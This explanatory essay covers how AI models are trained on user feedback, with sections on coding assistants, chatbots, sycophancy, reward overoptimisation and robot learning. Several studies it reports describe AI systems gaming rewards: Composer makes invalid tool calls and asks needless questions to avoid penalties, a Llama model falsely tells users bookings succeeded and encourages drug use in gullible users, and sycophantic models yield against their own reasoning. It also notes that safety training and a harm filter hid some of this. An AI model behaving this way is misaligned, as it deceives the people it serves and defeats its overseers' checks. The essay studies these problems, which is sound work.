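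Few developers have enough users to copy Cursor's method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source reproduction in which a language model, instead of real programmers, scored the suggestions from 0 to 10. A small model's average test score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, which was higher than the score of a model about 20 times its size. But these scores don't show whether programmers would have pressed Tab more often.

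### Composer learns from its users

In March 2026, Cursor announced that it was training Composer, its model for larger coding tasks, in a similar way. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that the main weakness of simulated coding sessions is that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Their method, which they call real-time reinforcement learning, uses real people instead.

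Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from sessions with the current version of Composer. Cursor's software turns users' responses into rewards and uses them to update the model's parameters. The new version then has to pass a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark, so that a harmful update doesn't reach customers. If it passes, Cursor releases it and starts collecting again. Each cycle takes about five hours. The batches have to be large because individual users' responses are noisy.

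Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, randomly assigning users to the old or new version. With the new version, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. Cursor was measuring its own product, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. If the percentages are relative and 80% of edits stayed in the code before, about 82% would have stayed afterwards. That would be a small improvement, but a company that can release several versions a day might accumulate many of them.

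The gains are also improvements in how users react. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence than a compliment because it has survived at least some use, but it may still contain a bug that nobody has found.

### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Cursor also found that Composer had learned to exploit the way the company calculated rewards. At first, Cursor threw out any example in which Composer made an invalid call to one of its tools, so invalid calls never received a negative reward. Genuine attempts at tasks where Composer was likely to fail often did, which made Composer less likely to attempt those tasks and more likely to make invalid calls instead. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

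In the other reward hack, Composer increasingly responded to risky tasks by asking the user a clarifying question instead of editing code. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. This hack was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, and the models that Cook and colleagues trained improved partly by holding back their guesses. But Composer's reward never discouraged further questions, so the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the fall and changed the reward.

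Cursor also deliberately gives Tab zero reward when it makes no suggestion, because it wants Tab to stay silent when a suggestion would probably be wrong. Composer's users had asked for work, so doing nothing was a failure that the reward didn't penalize.

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training, because a model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and processes its data. They also claim that cheating is harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users will object if their work isn't done, and their complaints serve as bug reports for each hack.

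This is plausible, but their examples support it only in part. The broken tool calls presumably annoyed users, but Cursor had been discarding those examples, so the annoyance never affected the reward. Staff discovered the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Live users can expose a hack if somebody measures more than the reward does. Jackson and colleagues also assume that the reward captures what users want, and a reward hack is a case where it doesn't.

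### Hearts, conversations and clicks

Meta's experience with hearts shows that users sometimes reward the hack itself. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive a heart, then used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each. The version that gave the prediction a small weight received 9.7% more hearts than the one that ignored it, and the version with three times that weight received 28% more. Hearts are rare, so even the larger increase was only from 10 hearts per 10,000 messages to about 13.

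Training for more hearts lowered the helpfulness score by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot with the larger weight said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.7%, and sometimes repeated it to a user who was still typing. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Yet across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained for hearts, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how many hearts each version received. A reward model can therefore predict users' reactions accurately without being a good measure of whether the answers are correct.

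Nie and colleagues, who work on customisable characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, decided that user signals were too noisy to be the main reward. They relied mostly on trained annotators, who compared pairs of responses to real conversations. They tried five user signals but used only two, whether the user replied within ten minutes and whether they gave a thumbs-up, and only to help select training examples. They then tested each new version on live users for a week to see whether more people used it than the previous version, and how much they used it.

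Seven of the eight versions the team released after the public launch did better than the one before. For the exception, the reward model scored the new version's responses higher than the old one's in 70.7% of comparisons based on user conversations, a larger share than for any successful version, yet use per active user fell by 2.9%. A second reward measure, based on conversations inside the company, had dropped to 43.7%. The team now treats a result above 65% as a warning that the chatbot has learned the reward model's quirks. As in Gwern's examples, a slow signal corrected a fast one. The slow signal here was how much people used the chatbots, which the company wanted to increase but which wasn't necessarily good for users.

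Shopping sites can measure orders, which are a slower signal than clicks but closer to an outcome. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that suggests searches on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In a ten-day A/B test, daily reinforcement learning on users' clicks raised the share of suggestions that people clicked. In a separate thirty-day test, the complete system raised the orders that followed from its suggestions by 10.3%, though this test doesn't show how much the daily updates contributed.

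### 127 simulated lives

Companies rarely publish what happens when a model learns from its users for months without supervision. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this in 127 simulated "lives", each lasting between 14 days and a year, using small language models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Every day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Every night a judge selected the attempts worth learning from, and the model trained on them, updating only a small set of added parameters.

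Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a product that fits a request. The models started at about 13 out of 100 on the exam that measured their progress, which used 50 tasks outside the training set. Kongsilp compared five judges.

| Judge | What the judge goes by | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
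| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the simulated user chose, read without error | 42 |
| Self | The model's review of its own attempt | 27 |
| Self with user | The same review, with the user's words added | 23 |
| Feedback sense | A separate model's reading of the user's reaction | 40 |

The score for the feedback sense comes from a second experiment with the same simulated user. Models that never learned anything scored 14.

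After a week, the self-judging models averaged 55, close to the 62 of the models trained on true outcomes, but their average fell by about half in the second week. Adding the user's words to the review didn't prevent the decline. Kongsilp ran five such models for a full year. They peaked at 52 around day 6, were back to 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three of them at zero. A model trained on true outcomes still scored 61 after a year. Three other designs for the added parameters, meant to protect earlier learning, didn't stop the decline either.

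These scores measure a narrow skill. Before training, the models bought something in 19% of the exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, they bought something in 99%, but their purchases matched the requests no better than before. They had mostly learned to finish the purchase, and a model that "collapsed" had stopped buying.

### Thanks for a failure

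Kongsilp tried to build a better judge with the feedback sense, a separate small model that reads the user's request, next move and words, but not the work itself. Its parameters stay fixed during a life, so the model being trained can't influence it. It can approve an attempt, reject it, or abstain if the reaction is unclear.

Kongsilp trained the first version on reactions from real conversations, using the satisfaction labels that Peng and colleagues published. That version worked fairly well with a simulated user who reacted plainly to each purchase. Four of its five lives scored between 34 and 59 on day 14, although none had learned from more than seven attempts.

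The second version learned from a larger model's labels and faced more realistic users, who were sometimes vague, or polite about failures. One shopper wanted loafers and the model bought nothing, but the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The feedback sense gave this reaction the top score. Three of the five lives learned from such failures (one to three each) on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 the next day, and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

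Kongsilp then built a third version that first checks whether the reaction clearly judges the result, and only then whether that judgment is good or bad. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. It also missed more real approval, recognising 59% of plain acceptances instead of 70%. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the scores of the models trained on true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night.

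The four successful lives then fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60. Their lessons had stayed clean, with failures making up at most 10%, but they received only about two a day, compared with 20 or more for the models trained on true outcomes. The shortage of lessons may explain the decline, although some lives in the earlier experiment kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Kongsilp notes that training a model on only two true outcomes a day would help settle the question.

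The last experiment used a customer-service benchmark in which the customer can't see the database that records whether the agent did the job. The feedback sense generally identified customers' reactions correctly, but customers were often grateful for work that had failed, and 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures. In 30 days, the share of exam tasks that the larger models completed fell from 23% to 4%.

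Before this training, Kongsilp ran a check and found that approval was evidence of success in retail tasks but of failure in airline tasks. In retail tasks, the feedback sense detected approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures, so by the selection odds rule its approval multiplied the odds of success by about eight. For airline tasks, the figures were 6% and 30%, so approval divided the odds by five. One likely reason is that some airline tasks require refusing the customer's request, and people rarely say thank you when they are refused. Peng and colleagues ran into the same problem with real users.

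The larger models got worse at some tasks even when they were trained on true outcomes. About three-quarters of the successful attempts came from airline tasks, which were easier for the models. After training on these attempts, the larger models improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which they had not been trained on. This suggests that correct feedback on one kind of task can harm performance on another, but each group had only three lives, and there was no untrained group for comparison.

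Across 97 of the two-week WebShop lives, the share of failures among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final exam score (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Kongsilp acknowledges that this overstates the effect of learning from failures, because a collapsed model produces almost nothing but failures, which then raise the share. Leaving out the models trained on true outcomes weakens the correlation to −0.61. The first night is better evidence, because the models had not yet had time to diverge. Of the 20 WebShop lives with a feedback sense, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with exam scores of 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

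It is uncertain how much of this applies to a commercial product. A single author ran the study and designed the WebShop users, and the models tested were far smaller than the ones most people use. A larger model may judge its own work better. Batch size also matters, because one misread thank-you can ruin a model that trains on a handful of attempts a night but would hardly affect one trained on Cursor's billions of tokens. But a larger batch only averages out mistakes that differ from user to user, so it will not help if most customers are grateful for a cancellation that never went through.

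Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do instead of what they say, since a customer who politely gives up still hasn't bought anything. Cursor already does this when it counts the edits that stay in the code. Later actions, such as returning a product or calling again about the same flight, can also reveal things that users didn't know at the time. That evidence comes late, and someone has to connect it to the original work. Jackson and colleagues expect Cursor's feedback to slow anyway, as Composer takes on hours-long jobs and users judge the finished result instead of each edit. The shop owner would still have thanked the model for its payment repair, but a refund request a month later could have shown that the repair had failed.

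## When does user approval lead a model away from the truth?

Training a model to maximize user approval reinforces every way of earning it, including ways that don't involve being right. Users often can't see what a model has done, or don't know enough to judge it. Many people like being told they are right. Users also tend to react within minutes, long before a bad repair or decision causes them problems. All of this raises the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that users approve. Most users make similar errors, so collecting more ratings doesn't help.

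### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or praising users when a candid answer would contradict or criticise them.

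OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

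A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can be enough to lead a model away from the truth. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings carry 30% of the weight, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery.

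OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, which is unsurprising if users' preference for agreeable answers was part of the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". The company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. After monitoring early use over the weekend, it changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

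The episode doesn't show how much of the damage came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separates them. User feedback also helped alert the company to the problem. People who complain about a model's personality have usually seen many of its answers, while a thumbs-up rates only one.

### Simulated users who reward bad behaviour

Five months earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had tested what happens when a developer optimises for user ratings alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model talked to these users, and the researchers trained it towards the conversations with especially good ratings and away from those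 with especially bad ones.

In one of the four settings, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error. Over several rounds, it learned to tell them the booking had gone through, to talk them out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened. In another setting, users said they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence and gave the model good ratings when it encouraged them, so it learned to do that. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions, and to leave out the risks when someone was wondering whether to try something harmful.

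Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the drugs-and-theft experiment with only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that a harmful answer could win their approval. These users' background information included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sensible advice, because this earned the most total reward. Such behaviour is easy to miss, since someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user.

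The researchers then tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety training into every round, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved scores on standard safety tests, which made the problem harder to detect. Second, they had a larger model, GPT-4o-mini, discard conversations in which it judged the chatbot's behaviour harmful. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking, which GPT-4o-mini was less likely to flag as harmful.

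Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour and didn't test real ones, so the study can't show how common such users are among real people. It does show that models trained this way can learn to identify them even when they are rare. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned the harmful behaviours.

### How easily do models give in?

More recent tests show that commercial models still abandon correct answers when users object. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is sure of a false belief and makes a new argument for it every turn, for up to 25 turns. In one example, the user insists that traffic lights detect cars by weight, when they actually use metal-detecting sensors. A second set of conversations began with questions that presupposed a stereotype. The table shows how often each model eventually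 asserted the user's false belief as its own.

| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model never answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, which may have affected its own result. Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 messages, so the five-turn figures are probably closer to everyday use.

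Tang and colleagues analysed turns in which a model gave in and its written reasoning was available. In 50% to 89% of these turns, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Teaching a model more facts would not fix this kind of error, because the correct position is already in its reasoning.

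Users may also like a model less for holding its ground. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and measured its accuracy after repeated challenges. Its accuracy was 59.6% with no special instructions, 81.9% when it was told to put accuracy before agreement, and 8.7% when it was told to agree and validate. All the versions did about equally well on ordinary questions without pressure.

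Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss topics such as the four-day working week with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, the accurate version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the version without special instructions averaged 4.41 and 4.26. Telling the model to be even more agreeable didn't raise its ratings further. In a separate study, people used the versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the researchers detected no difference in the quality of the final emails. The researchers measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so these results don't show that people prefer false answers. People may have disliked the accurate version's tone.

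*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a large analysis by Meta researchers, also complicates the idea that people generally reward flattery. It examined three collections of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer in a larger share of comparisons than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but in most comparisons the two answers were equally agreeable. People often preferred agreement when the user was right.

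When a user made an invalid moral claim, the difference was 23.4 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models. In Community Alignment, for which researchers recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, it was −2.3 points, meaning the annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answers. So how much approval favours agreement depends on who gives it and how they are asked. Sycophancy can also arise after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

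Even a weak preference for agreement can matter, though, because training can push in the same direction thousands of times.

### How far can training follow a proxy?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true performance changes as a model is trained harder on an imperfect reward. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimised language models against these proxies while tracking the gold reward.

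The gold reward rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve closely fitted this formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the original model, and d measures how far training has moved the model. To calculate d, take the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the original, average this over answers written by the trained model, and take the square root. The coefficient α reflects how much gold reward the model gains per unit of distance before the losses set in. It is lower when the proxy's scores contain random noise, because some of the training then optimizes for the noise. The coefficient β determines how quickly the proxy becomes less accurate as answers become less like its training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better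 in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after the extra words stop helping.

If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gain is 1.0 at a distance of 1 and peaks at about 1.8 at a distance of 4.5. It then falls to 1.3 at 8 and 0.1 at 12, and by 15 it is −1.2, so the model is worse than before training. The peak is always at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. A developer who sees only the proxy's score can't detect this decline.

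Later work supports the rise and fall more strongly than it supports the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula fitted those results well, but so did a simple quadratic curve in d.

Gao and colleagues had also seen that more comparisons delay the decline, but found no clear rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on d², the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

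√min(log M, K)

It makes sense to let the model move until d² is about log M, as going further risks over-optimisation. Extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns. By this rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in the experiments, would raise the best gain by only about 40%. The rule closely fitted the measurements, though these experiments too used a reward model in place of people.

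Fresh feedback can help more. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the training into k equal stages, with new ratings and a new reward model before each, would add βd log k to the final gain. In the example above, four stages of length 3 would produce a gain of 6.7, compared with 0.1 from one stage of length 12. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up, which can't hold forever, but it is still a good argument for the kind of frequent retraining Cursor does.

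But in all these calculations, the rater is right by definition. They describe the gap between a reward model and the people it imitates. Gao and colleagues say their experiments leave out the further gap between people's ratings and what they really want. Fresh ratings bring a model back towards what users approve of, so they don't correct a false answer that users approve of.

### When the judges learn from the model

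Using the model may also change users' judgments. Suppose it tells thousands of programmers that payment companies discard repeated order numbers. Some of them repeat this in tutorials, which are used to train the next model and are also read by the programmers who rate its answers. Their ratings then partly repeat what an earlier model wrote, even though they look like independent confirmation. The roughly tenfold rise in invented references in biomedical papers since 2023 suggests that such errors are already getting into sources that people and search tools rely on.

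*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that such feedback loops will eventually make a population certain of false beliefs. In its mathematical model, N − 1 people repeatedly take noisy measurements of a quantity. A language model combines their beliefs, giving each a weight λ₁, and reports the result back to everyone. Each person adds this to their own evidence with a weight λ₂, not realising that it already includes what they told the model earlier. They therefore count the same evidence twice and pass their inflated confidence back to the model.

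Each time beliefs pass from the people to the model and back, old confidence is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is below 1, the old confidence fades with each pass and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the old confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Early errors then outweigh everything people learn later, and the group settles on a wrong value. With 100 people, the factor exceeds 1 when both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, are only slightly above 0.1.

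This depends on the model adding up people's beliefs as if each were new evidence. If it averaged them, with λ₁ equal to 1/(N − 1), the multiplier would be λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge also work against lock-in.

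The evidence from actual language models is suggestive at best. In one simulation, 100 AI agents with opinions taken from Reddit repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had learned its views from them. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. But they never received any new facts, so the simulation can't show whether new facts would have prevented this.

Qiu and colleagues also examined a year of WildChat conversations. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages switched from rising to falling, or began to fall faster, at each of three dates when a new GPT version replaced an old one. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures showed a decline, but only two of the declines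 were statistically significant. Variety may also have fallen just because people learned what the chatbot was good for, so a decline does not necessarily mean more error.

### Better-informed approval

Developers can avoid relying on users' snap judgments by asking them later, checking the outcome directly, consulting experts, or giving more weight to users who have to live with the results. Critics of training on approval sometimes overlook these options.

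The best experimental evidence supports asking users for their judgments later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small models as shopping assistants. Simulated customers, who couldn't see all the features, chose one of three products or bought nothing. When customers rated the assistant immediately after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training, but the true value of their purchases fell until it was negative. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant claimed that two of the three had it when none did.

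Liang and colleagues then showed the raters a simulation of what happened after the purchase before asking for a rating. With this change, satisfaction and true value rose together, and the assistant told the customer that no television had 8K. Real people in an online study also made better choices with this assistant and were more satisfied.

The simulated outcome helps because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the assistant was. Even an inaccurate simulator doesn't reward the assistant for misleading the customer. The simulator can still be wrong about the world, like the simulated payment company in the online shop's tests, and waiting for the real outcome instead takes time.

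When an outcome leaves a record, checking that record avoids the need to wait or use a simulator. In the booking experiment, a program could have looked for a reservation, which the user had no way to see. Kongsilp's simulated shopping assistants learned more from true outcomes than from any interpretation of users' reactions. This method doesn't work for advice about a career or a marriage, because there is no such record to check.

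Experts can judge some of these cases. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o when the ratings looked good, though this is only one anecdote and they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. Paid raters have another advantage, as Williams and colleagues point out, because the model usually knows nothing about them and can't tailor its answers to their individual weaknesses. But it can still learn tricks that work on most raters. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which training on human feedback led models to mislead paid raters about factual questions and code.

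Users who are harmed by a mistake have the strongest reason to care about it, and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how users rate conversations that could harm them. The researchers used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for cases in which it might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and severe distortion of beliefs occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-ups than average.

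Users gave below-average ratings when they appeared to have acted on Claude's moral judgments or sent messages it had written for them. Some of those who sent the messages regretted it, and one said "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings. They had experienced the consequences, but their new beliefs shaped how they understood them.

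## What does physical interaction add?

Physical results don't depend on what anyone believes. People who act on a false belief may read the consequences as confirmation, but a robot that misses a cup ends up with an empty hand. Researchers disagree about whether machines need this kind of feedback. Some think a machine can't properly understand the world without a body, some think any reliable outside feedback is enough, and some think a good simulation can replace physical interaction.

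### Does a model need a body?

Supporters of embodied cognition hold that intelligence has to develop through acting in the physical world. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that having a body matters, but does not claim that intelligence requires one. Animals first learn what their actions do, and human language builds on that knowledge. Developers of robot models usually work in the opposite order, adding movement to a model already trained mostly on text and pictures, so experience of acting comes late and makes up a small part of the training. The paper gives the example of a robot asked to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile. The robot has to know whether it can reach the cup and how to grasp it without breaking it, which language alone may not teach.

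Their evidence comes mostly from studies of brains. Some neurons in a rat fire when the animal is at a particular place. When researchers trained rats to hold down a lever until a changing tone reached a target pitch, such neurons also fired at particular pitches. In another study, people learned how competent and popular some fictional characters were. When they reasoned about these characters, their brain activity showed a pattern like the one seen during navigation. Brains seem to reuse their navigation machinery for more abstract thinking.

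This shows how evolution produced one kind of mind, but other routes might also work. Pezzulo and colleagues note that parts of the navigation system are active even before an animal has explored anything. The animal inherits them from ancestors that did explore, much as a language model gets knowledge from the text of writers who had bodies.

Ma and Narayanan think intelligence requires feedback but not a body. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They think all of these except prediction need outside feedback, which the internet could supply. They imagine a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It sells code fixes and small programs, learns which work pays best, and does more of it. When it gets stuck, for instance on a website that blocks bots, a cooperative person follows its instructions.

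Ma and Narayanan's argument depends heavily on their definition of intelligence. They accept that physical intuition may require a body, but reply that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. That intuition would still matter to someone who wants a model to design a gearbox. Whether feedback can correct an error depends on which facts the feedback covers, and income from code fixes carries no information about how tightly to grip a wet glass. Ma and Narayanan also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build.

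Other researchers would put a simulated body in a simulated world. A physics simulator can enforce gravity and collisions and repeat a scene thousands of times without breaking anything. But like the simulated payment company in the online shop's tests, it contains only what its makers thought to include. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a warehouse simulation at Fetch Robotics in which people always walked to the nearest robot. Real people didn't, and this small difference greatly affected how well the company's algorithms performed. Another company's robot could walk on almost every surface but failed on an unusually grippy carpet.

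*Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) adds that simulations and videos help only once someone has connected them to actions, contacts and rewards. A video of a person opening a jar doesn't show how hard the hand squeezes, or which motor commands would make a robot's gripper do the same. Recordings that include a robot's own actions are scarce. DROID, a well-known collection from hundreds of scenes, contains about 76,000 demonstrations but only 350 hours of interaction.

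### Putting a language model in charge of a robot

General language models now provide a partial test of these views. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was briefly the top model on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built specially for robots. This counts against the view that physical experience must come first, but the ranking depended on the mix of tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that required some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, and struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The specialised models showed the reverse pattern. Astra also has to pause for seconds to plan its next movement, which is too slow for most robot work.

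In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot by writing code, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model got five practice runs at each of ten tasks, could save instructions for itself, and was then tested in scenes with new layouts and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts they placed only five dishes in the dishwasher. Grasping was the main difficulty, and whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms.

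The firm also ran a test similar to Pezzulo and colleagues' fragile cup. It told the models that a dish was breakable, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once. The models could surely define "fragile", but that didn't make their grip gentle enough.

Some of these failures may come from how the model is connected to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot. In another experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. It succeeded in five of ten attempts. With better control software, the same model succeeded in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

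Physical skill may also require less sensing than people expect. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an expert who devised difficult tests for these robots said he had thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to do both using only cameras and more demonstrations. This doesn't show how a robot can become better than its demonstrations.

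### How a robot learns from its own attempts

A robot's *policy* is the program, usually a neural network, that turns what its sensors detect into its next movement. Developers often train a policy to imitate demonstrations in which a person steers the robot by remote control. If the gripper drifts slightly off course, it may reach a position that no demonstration covered, make a worse mistake there, and drift further. Practice helps because it produces training data that includes the robot's own mistakes.

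*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, Physical Intelligence's method for learning from practice. RECAP starts with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations to turn images and instructions into movements. For each task, the developers fine-tune this model on further demonstrations and then let the robot try. People mark every attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over when the robot goes wrong and shows it how to avoid or recover from the mistake.

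A single mark at the end doesn't show which of the many movements were good. RECAP therefore trains a second network, the *value function*, to look at the scene and estimate how long the robot still needs. Each time step costs one point, and failure costs a large number of points. The value V is the expected total of the points still to come, so it is higher when the robot is closer to finishing. The advantage of a short stretch of movement is

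A = points during the stretch + V afterwards − V before

Suppose the value function estimates that a coffee will take another 100 seconds, so V is −100 in seconds. The robot spends two seconds locking the coffee holder into the machine, and the estimate falls to 90 seconds. The advantage is −2 − 90 + 100, or +8. If the robot had fumbled instead and the estimate had risen to 115 seconds, the advantage would have been −17.

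The software then labels each movement "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether it beats a threshold set for the task. It always labels the experts' corrections positive. It trains the policy to reproduce all the movements, with each movement's label as part of the input. When the robot works on its own, it always receives the positive label, so failed attempts can stay in the training data without teaching the robot to fail. This design also doesn't need the probability of each output, which the method in the leap-year example requires and which is hard to compute for the smooth movements this policy produces.

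Each round starts from the original pretrained model and uses all the data collected for the task so far. Amin and colleagues found that this helped prevent drift over several rounds.

The RECAP experiments covered folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. On the espresso task and a varied laundry task, learning from practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

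Four robots made two rounds of 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, with no expert corrections, and successes per hour rose by half. Boxes were harder, and successes per hour fell after the first round before doubling after the second. Each of those rounds included 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. In another test, the robot often left a shirt's collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, this time without corrections, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. Two standard training methods did much worse on the T-shirts and shorts with the same data, so the gains depended on the training method as well as the feedback.

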